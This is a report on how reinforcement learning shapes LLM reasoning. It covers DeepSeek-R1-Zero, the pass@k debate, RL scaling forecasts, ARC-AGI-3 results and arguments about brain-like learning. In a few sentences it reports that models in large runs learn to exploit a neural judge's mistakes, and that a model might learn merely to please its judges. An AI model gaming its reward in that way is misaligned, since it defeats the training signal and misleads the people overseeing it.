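A weak model can make up for a low success rate with more attempts, but this often takes more compute than using a stronger model. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time needs 50 times as many attempts per success as one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The weaker model therefore uses more compute per success unless each of its attempts takes no more than one-fiftieth of the compute of a stronger model's attempt.

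*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no signal from the questions just beyond its reach, which would teach it the most. The paper argues that the model needs some outside structure before rewards can help, and proposes a curriculum. A typical curriculum starts with easier questions and moves to harder ones as the model improves. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on a hard one from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the share of groups of attempts with at least one success would rise about ninefold.

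Success rates depend on the questions as well as the model. A small model that never solves a competition problem may get a third of simple sums right, which is more than enough for reinforcement learning to work. A team with little compute can therefore invent and test a reinforcement learning method on easy questions, but it can't tell from those tests how much the method would improve a stronger model.

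### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero developed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the company trained R1 and an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually train a base model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. The team skipped that step for R1-Zero because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model explored.

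The team prompted R1-Zero only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each in a marked section. Programs checked the final answer and the layout, and nothing scored the reasoning. The team avoided using a second neural network as a judge because they had found that models in large runs learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

At the start of training, the model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in a single attempt. By the end it solved 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when the team took the most common answer from several attempts. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. It also had faults that the reward did not penalise, such as poor readability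 and switching between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

Accuracy and answer length both rose sharply after about 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps because the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. An observer who didn't know about the change might have mistaken the rise for a new ability.

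R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took relatively little compute. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for about 5.3 million attempts in all. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the total would be roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, excluding the extra compute for attention over long texts. That is below today's 10^23 threshold for a small-scale experiment. But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over 50 times more.

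The expensive base model mattered because it could already solve some of the problems. If it had a 15.6 per cent chance of solving each question on any attempt, 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success. DeepSeek also notes that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The team believes this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The model probably learned some of its self-checking from pretraining too, since text of this kind contains many examples of people and models reconsidering a step.

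### Teaching a small model directly

DeepSeek also tried to give smaller models the same skill, both by running the same reinforcement learning on them and by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate solutions written by a large one. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that distillation worked better, and that distilled models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. Distillation used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

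A smaller model can therefore carry out reasoning that it has trouble finding by trial and error. Small models that learned to write out long addition showed a similar gap.

Part of the reason is that a worked solution provides a target for every token, perhaps thousands of them, whereas an attempt at a problem provides only one mark, right or wrong. That mark carries one bit of information on average if the model succeeds half the time, 0.29 bits if it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and only about 0.01 bits if it succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time.

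The comparison leaves open whether small models can find such skills themselves. Distillation benefits from the compute used to train the larger model, so the two methods did not have equal resources. With a curriculum, more attempts or a better method, reinforcement learning on the small model might have closed some of the gap. But distillation cannot help a developer be the first to find a skill, because a larger model must already have it.

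### What a modest run can reproduce

Other groups soon built open systems for this kind of training, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. By late 2026, university researchers were routinely running such experiments on mid-sized models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems. They started from a base version of Qwen3 and a version of Gemma 3 that had already been trained to follow instructions.

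Each run took 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, a run would have used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at full speed could perform that in four or five days, though in practice they would take longer because chips run far below full speed when generating text. The runs needed so little compute mainly because Alibaba and Google had already pretrained the models.

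Both models got better at mathematics, which reproduced the central result, but the experiments did not reproduce a general improvement in reasoning. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training data raised one model's scores and lowered the other's. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but did not raise its scores on every task.

Cheng and colleagues also tested distillation, using 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Distillation made the Gemma model worse at everything they tested outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model improved on some knowledge and planning tasks, and it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one set of graduate-level science questions. Distillation seems to work best when the student resembles the teacher, which limits how far DeepSeek's comparison applies to other pairs of models.

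### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model already produces at least occasionally. Some researchers conclude that it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. To test this, they let a model try each question k times and count the question as solved if any attempt is right. This score, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a question with success rate p per attempt.

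*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on several mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models consistently overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

A made-up test with two questions shows how that can happen. The base model solves the first question half the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first question 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

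| Attempts per question | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training made this model more useful to someone who asks once, but it also removed a rare way of solving the harder question.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. The problem is serious for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given question right at least once. A base model's answers also tend to vary more than a trained model's, so it has more chances to guess correctly. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, the trained models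 were ahead at every value of k. Their result depends on judging long chains of reasoning accurately, which is harder than checking a number.

Another objection concerns the length and coverage of the training. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve problems beyond the base model's reach, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model did badly. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes a similar view, that base models remain competitive only in specialised subjects for which pretraining has prepared them well. But its own conclusion is closer to that of Yue and colleagues, that the current method mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. As an extreme case, it suggests that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2.

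The most recent results, from Cheng and colleagues in October 2026, include both patterns. Usually, and especially in mathematics, training raised the score for one attempt and lowered the score for 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised both of the Qwen model's scores, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024. On a set of competitive programming problems, the 1,024-attempt score rose or fell depending on whether the training data included code.

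The team also compared the strategies the Qwen model used on 240 questions, such as exhaustive search or algebra, in 16 attempts per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. This doesn't prove that training created the strategy, because a strategy the base model used in 5 per cent of its attempts would have a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16.

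A higher pass@1,024 score doesn't prove that training produced a new skill either. Suppose training raises the success rate on a question from one in 4,096 to one in 256. The chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts then rises from 22 to 98 per cent, even though the model already had the skill. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

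No finite number of attempts can distinguish an absent ability from an extremely rare one, so the dispute is partly about words. In practice, a skill that goes from working once in 4,000 attempts to working half the time is a new ability for the user. The evidence for the "more reliable" side is encouraging for researchers with little compute. If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies rare successes, they can look for those successes by sampling a base model many times, without training it. The BoxNet result suggests that such a search can miss some of what training would bring out. The search also requires a base model that succeeds often enough for sampling to find the successes, and for hard tasks that has so far meant a model with expensive pretraining.

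### GPT-4o and o3

Comparisons of models with the same pretraining loss give an idea of how much can change after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, and Kaplan compared their capabilities using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists the figures for two more OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
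|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these models, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum.

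The gap between GPT-4o and o3 appears on Epoch AI's public version of the index as well as on Anthropic's. On the public version, the GPT-4o releases score 128 to 130 and o3 scores 147, and o3's confidence interval does not overlap with theirs. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

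Reinforcement learning may not account for all 22 points. OpenAI may have changed other parts of post-training, and o3 uses more compute on each question because it writes out much more reasoning before it answers. But a model has to learn to use that extra reasoning well, and R1-Zero learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that an experimenter who measures only pretraining loss can overlook a major advance.

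### Forecasting large reinforcement learning runs

Scaling laws for pretraining usually predict a large model from several small ones. Forecasts for reinforcement learning are less ambitious, and mostly extend the early part of a run on the same model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits the share of problems solved better than the power laws that researchers use for pretraining:

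score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / compute)^B)

R is the score before training, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Researchers can use the formula to distinguish methods that improve the score quickly from methods that reach a higher ceiling, which they cannot do by comparing scores at only one amount of compute.

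The ceiling is hard to estimate early on. The table compares two hypothetical methods that both start at 20 per cent, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches half its gain at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 80 per cent and reaches half its gain at 16,000.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.5% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
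| 4,000 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 71.7% |

Ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference between these methods after 4,000 GPU-hours, yet they eventually differ by 15 points. Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training from most of their fits. They also tested their forecasts on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit shows that progress on that kind of problem is predictable, but doesn't show that the skill will carry over to other kinds.

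*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a large project that used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. It reports that a larger model matched an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This would be expected if stronger models get more successes to learn from, but the one-sixth figure leaves out the additional pretraining that the larger model needed.

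Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley tested the S-shaped curve against a simpler rule, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, as Meta had reported for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the score for the run on mathematics alone kept rising as the simpler rule predicted, while the score for the run that included programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less so for individual programming and planning tests.

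A reliable forecast over a doubling of compute can help researchers decide whether to continue a run. Predicting a frontier run from one a thousand times smaller requires a much larger extrapolation, and the choice between two formulas that look identical at step 200 would affect the result far more.

No published study yet shows how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale, as one does for replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Researchers have examined related questions, such as how returns from reinforcement learning depend on earlier pretraining. Forethought expects the gain to grow strongly with scale, because small models succeed too rarely and their performance levels off lower, but calls the matter deeply uncertain.

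The gain is hard to calculate even for a single model, as the OpenAI figures show. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss about 0.027 lower. If the score kept rising at that rate as loss fell, a model without o3's later training would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3's score. OpenAI has not published the scaling law for its own test data, which is needed to convert that difference in loss into compute. One pair of models also cannot show whether the gain would have been larger or smaller for a weaker base model.

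To measure the trend, a team would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to base models of several sizes, then estimate how much more pretraining each would have needed to reach the same result without it. Forethought adds that the greatest value of reinforcement learning is probably in helping models with unfamiliar tasks, for which no agreed measure exists. The result would also depend on the training tasks, and Anthropic alone has thousands of training environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A small model might gain little from most of them and a great deal from a few that suit its level, so the team's choice of environments could even determine whether the measured benefit rises or falls with model size.

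## What do current models still lack, and does more scale supply it?

A model may fail at a task because it is too small, because its developers never gave it suitable training material, or because its way of learning cannot produce the skill. These causes are hard to tell apart while models still fail at the task, but gaps in ability that have since closed offer some clues. One of the widest gaps to close in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

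### From under 1 per cent to 100 in eight months

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each game in its ARC-AGI-3 test shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge from books should help little.

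A model gets credit for finishing a level in few moves:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score for one level can't exceed 115 per cent. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first of six levels, in as many actions as a person, earns less than 5 per cent for the game.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
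|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, on easier games |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

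When the foundation says people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of ten testers solved each one completely. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48 per cent on the 25 public games. The human action count in the formula is a demanding standard because it is the median among people who finished the level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win.

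### Compute, method or test setup?

Part of the rise came from how testers connected the models to the games. In July, the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 pictures, while people need around 50 moves for one of the longer levels.

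When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with no change to the model. The public games are easier than the private ones, on which it scored 7.8 per cent. That private score was a poor guide to its reasoning, because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

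More elaborate setups raised scores further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this setup, unchanged models scored 95 to 99 per cent on the public games. The team measured these scores itself, and it re-ran low-scoring games with another model or setting, keeping the better result. Such gains may also fail to carry over to new games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a specially built setup that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

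Still, the setup cannot explain most of the rise. Between July and September, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. With reasoning retained, it rose from 38.3 per cent on the easier games to 99.9 per cent on the harder ones. The new model therefore added at least about 55 points with either setup.

Outsiders can't tell how many of those points came from compute and how many from method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. The newsletter Latent Space calls the model OpenAI's "first Stargate and lightly looped" one. This suggests that OpenAI used more compute, from its Stargate data centres, and also changed the design so that data passes through some layers more than once. OpenAI may also have trained the model on similar games.

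Using the ability soon took little hardware, whatever it took to develop. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on a competition's public leaderboard with one GPU and a nine-hour limit. It used a compressed version of an open model with 176 billion parameters, and did not train on the test games. Pretraining the open model took far more than one GPU. The score isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the setup was different.

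### Telling the explanations apart

Once testers have ruled out a faulty setup, each explanation for a gap predicts a different experimental result.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little scale | Larger models trained in the same way do better, along a trend that continues |
| Missing data or tasks | A model of the same size does much better after training on examples, including on new cases |
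| Missing method | More size and more examples help little, but a new procedure helps at the same compute |

The original ARC-AGI test, from 2019, is a fairly clear example of models lacking a method. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20 per cent for five years, while developers scaled up pretraining enormously. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models still did badly in March 2026. Scores rose when models such as o1 and o3 learned to reason at length before answering.

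Training material seems to have helped later. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, which its instructions didn't mention, so it had probably seen many such puzzles. The explanations can also overlap, because a new method may work only with a strong base model, as reinforcement learning on hard problems does.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested two open model families, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics questions from the MMLU exam stayed at 19 to 20 per cent at every size, although loss fell by 31 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent. Flat scores are easy to misread, but Marín calls this result a capability ceiling on knowledge-intensive tasks and recommends investigating other designs, such as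 models that look facts up.

Too little scale would explain the result just as well. The largest OPT model in the study trained on about 180 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In results Wei and colleagues collected in 2022, models needed about ten times that much compute before their MMLU scores rose clearly above guessing. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and leaves open whether the pattern holds for other models.

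The measurements are also unreliable. A model could score 20 per cent on Marín's 250 mathematics questions by always picking the same letter, if that letter was the right answer to 50 of them. In a second experiment, two of the same OPT models scored 50 and 44 per cent on MMLU questions. Those figures and a third, 18.8 per cent, are all multiples of one sixteenth after rounding, so the sample may have been only 16 questions.

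### A profile of GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) covers a broader set of gaps. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its total score gives equal weight to ten areas of ability from a standard theory of human intelligence.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
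| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, which is further evidence against a lasting limit in that area, though OpenAI had changed the data and methods as well as the scale. Three areas did not improve between the two models. On retrieval, both scored zero for avoiding made-up facts.

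At least one of GPT-5's gaps has since narrowed or closed. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which the profile tests with tasks such as sorting cards by a hidden rule when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". ARC-AGI-3 requires a similar skill in more complicated settings, and the best models of late 2026 do better on it than the typical person who finishes a level.

The total depends on weighting all areas equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which falls close to zero if any one part does. GPT-5's working memory score is 43.8 per cent as an ordinary average but 1.9 per cent as a geometric mean. The right choice depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another,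 which cannot be determined from either kind of average.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

The profile's memory questions test whether a model can, for example, summarise the ending of a novel draft the user showed it the day before, or format a balance sheet by a standard the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every part. These results are over a year old and cover none of the 2026 models.

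Scale alone may not let models learn from new experience, because a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. A model ten times larger would also begin each conversation with no trace of the last one. To store new experience in the parameters, developers would have to keep training the model after release, and some researchers are looking for ways to do this.

The alternative is to store memories as text outside the model. Frieder's game-playing agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which they consulted after losing their earlier context. Reynolds regards outside storage as a way to fake persistence, but a file works well for a user who wants yesterday's grocery list.

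Scale or better training can also improve how models use such notes. In ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. The model invented a shorthand in which one short line could record the level, the position of a rotating part and the lengths of several mechanisms. Better notes probably account for some of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in that setup.

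These games last only hours, and their rules are easy to write down. Skills that people learn through practice, such as knowing which customers need careful handling, may be harder to put into notes. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same job for several months. One copy would only keep notes, while the other would also have its parameters updated. If both did equally well on new work, lasting memory would not require a new learning method.

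### Learning from few examples

Within a single task, the best models now learn from very little experience. On average, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human median. But its best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 to $18.

In pretraining, models still need far more examples than people do. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Assuming about three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need around 250,000 years to read that much text.

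Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a larger model reaches a given loss with less text, but only up to a point. Even an infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens, or some 5,500 years of reading, to match Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion. Developers who scale up usually increase the amount of text too. If the formula holds, the rest of the gap between models and people must come from the data, the method, or the head start that evolution gives people.

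Researchers can study this problem cheaply by training small models from scratch on puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model learned only from around a thousand puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44 per cent of the original ARC-AGI's public test puzzles and 7 per cent of the harder second version's. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original test's private puzzles.

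Small models have improved since. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69 per cent on the second version's public leaderboard in 2026. Competitors often generate extra training puzzles, so this large gain may partly reflect more data rather than more efficient learning.

### Reliability on long tasks

METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

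For older models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula that converts a general capability score into a time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

| Model | Capability score | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

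These are estimates from a fitted curve, but they suggest that changes after pretraining improved performance on long tasks more than lower pretraining loss did, as with general capability scores. o3's implied horizon is 15 times GPT-4o's, while GPT-4.5's is only about three times GPT-4o's. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so the comparison doesn't rule out scale as a cause.

A success rate of 50 per cent is too low for much real work. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If it succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time on tasks of about 4 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. To be 99 per cent reliable on 27-hour tasks, it would need a time horizon 69 times longer, which models would reach in a little under two years at the current pace. Real agents can notice and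 repair some mistakes, so the actual figures may be better or worse than this simple calculation implies.

The gap therefore remains but is closing quickly, at least for tasks that a program can check. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model is a real advance but says nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust its abilities are. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

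### Judgement on work that is hard to score

In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

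The contrast suggests that models lack suitable training tasks. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in moments, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction works, so such work is hard to use in reinforcement learning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only when the base model knows enough about it and exact feedback is available. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern, because a computer could check every step. It also shows that models can do highly original work when someone can verify it.

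However, METR found that models are also improving on hard-to-score work, so training on checkable tasks, or better pretraining, may carry over to some extent. Judging work only as "useful" or "not useful" can hide such progress, just as exact-match scoring hides gradual improvement in arithmetic. Asking staff to rank evaluations designed by several generations of models would show whether newer models are getting closer to designing useful ones.

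Researchers could test the missing-task explanation by training a model on a few hundred research plans that experts have scored, then having different experts judge its plans in an unfamiliar field. A clear improvement would suggest that the model had lacked suitable examples. If the model merely learned to please the judges, more examples of the same kind would not be enough. DeepSeek ran into this problem when it used neural networks as judges in large runs, so models may need a better way to learn from imperfect feedback.

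Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If the foundation finds a reliable way to score invention, developers will be able to use the same approach for training.

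## Could a different way of learning be found on modest hardware?

If today's models need a better learning method rather than more size or training material, inventing it may not require a large data centre. The main reason to think so is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and learns languages, mathematics and trades from far less text than a language model does. Some researchers conclude that a much better learning algorithm exists and that a small group could find it with a few chips.

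### The brain as proof

Steven Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AI safe, and hopes that nobody finds the brain's algorithm before that work is done. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues like this:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is built from about 100 million similar units. Byrnes takes it to be a single general learning algorithm that starts out random.
2. The design has to fit in the genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet it went on to produce farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah.
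3. A fairly simple algorithm with these abilities therefore exists, and nobody understands it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex, and simulations based on them are toys.
4. Different learning algorithms turn compute into performance at different rates, so the scaling laws of language models don't apply to this one.

Byrnes guesses that training an AI of human ability would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as the baseline, so his guess comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold for a small-scale experiment. Ten H100s at full speed could do that much computation in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he expects. He doesn't defend his guess in the post, and says it rests on his opinions about what the brain computes.

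He also thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better than people in nearly every field. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like learner would have to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so its developers would have solved most of the hard problems before anyone noticed it. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy, whereas a language model trained on text with no grammar would not invent a grammar.

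### Does a new method mature quickly?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) uses the history of language models as evidence. Byrnes accepts that the Transformer made a huge difference, but he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training less than ten times more efficient, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five other changes and perhaps 2 for everything else. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which would be about a 4,000-fold improvement over the same eight years. Byrnes attributes the difference largely to the Transformer's advantage growing with scale, which makes a single old invention look like continuing progress.

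As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes splits the saving into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

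If a new method also came close to its limit soon after its invention, most of its benefit would arrive at once. Byrnes calls the history weak evidence for this. He has never trained a language model, and within days of publishing he raised his main estimate from between 3 and 5 to 10. His count also starts after the Transformer appeared, when researchers had already worked on neural networks for some sixty years, so it measures how fast they refined a discovery, not how long they took to make it.

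### Sutskever's narrower claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough computing power for tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Computers are now so powerful, he argued, that proving an idea may take only a small share of the computing power the largest companies own. His examples include the Transformer and AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two graphics chips.

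Sutskever most wants to fix generalisation, because he thinks models learn far less from their experience than people do. Evolution could explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He takes this as a sign that the brain has a better general learning method. He has ideas about that method but won't discuss them in public.

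Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after others had validated it with more and more compute. He asked how a company with fifty ideas and less compute than its rivals would recognise the next Transformer among them. Sutskever agreed about the history, but replied that his company had raised $3 billion, and that rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

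Three billion dollars is modest only by OpenAI's standards. Sutskever claims that a new idea doesn't need the very largest machines, but he doesn't claim that a gaming card would be enough. He also accepts that more compute helps to build the best system. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing.

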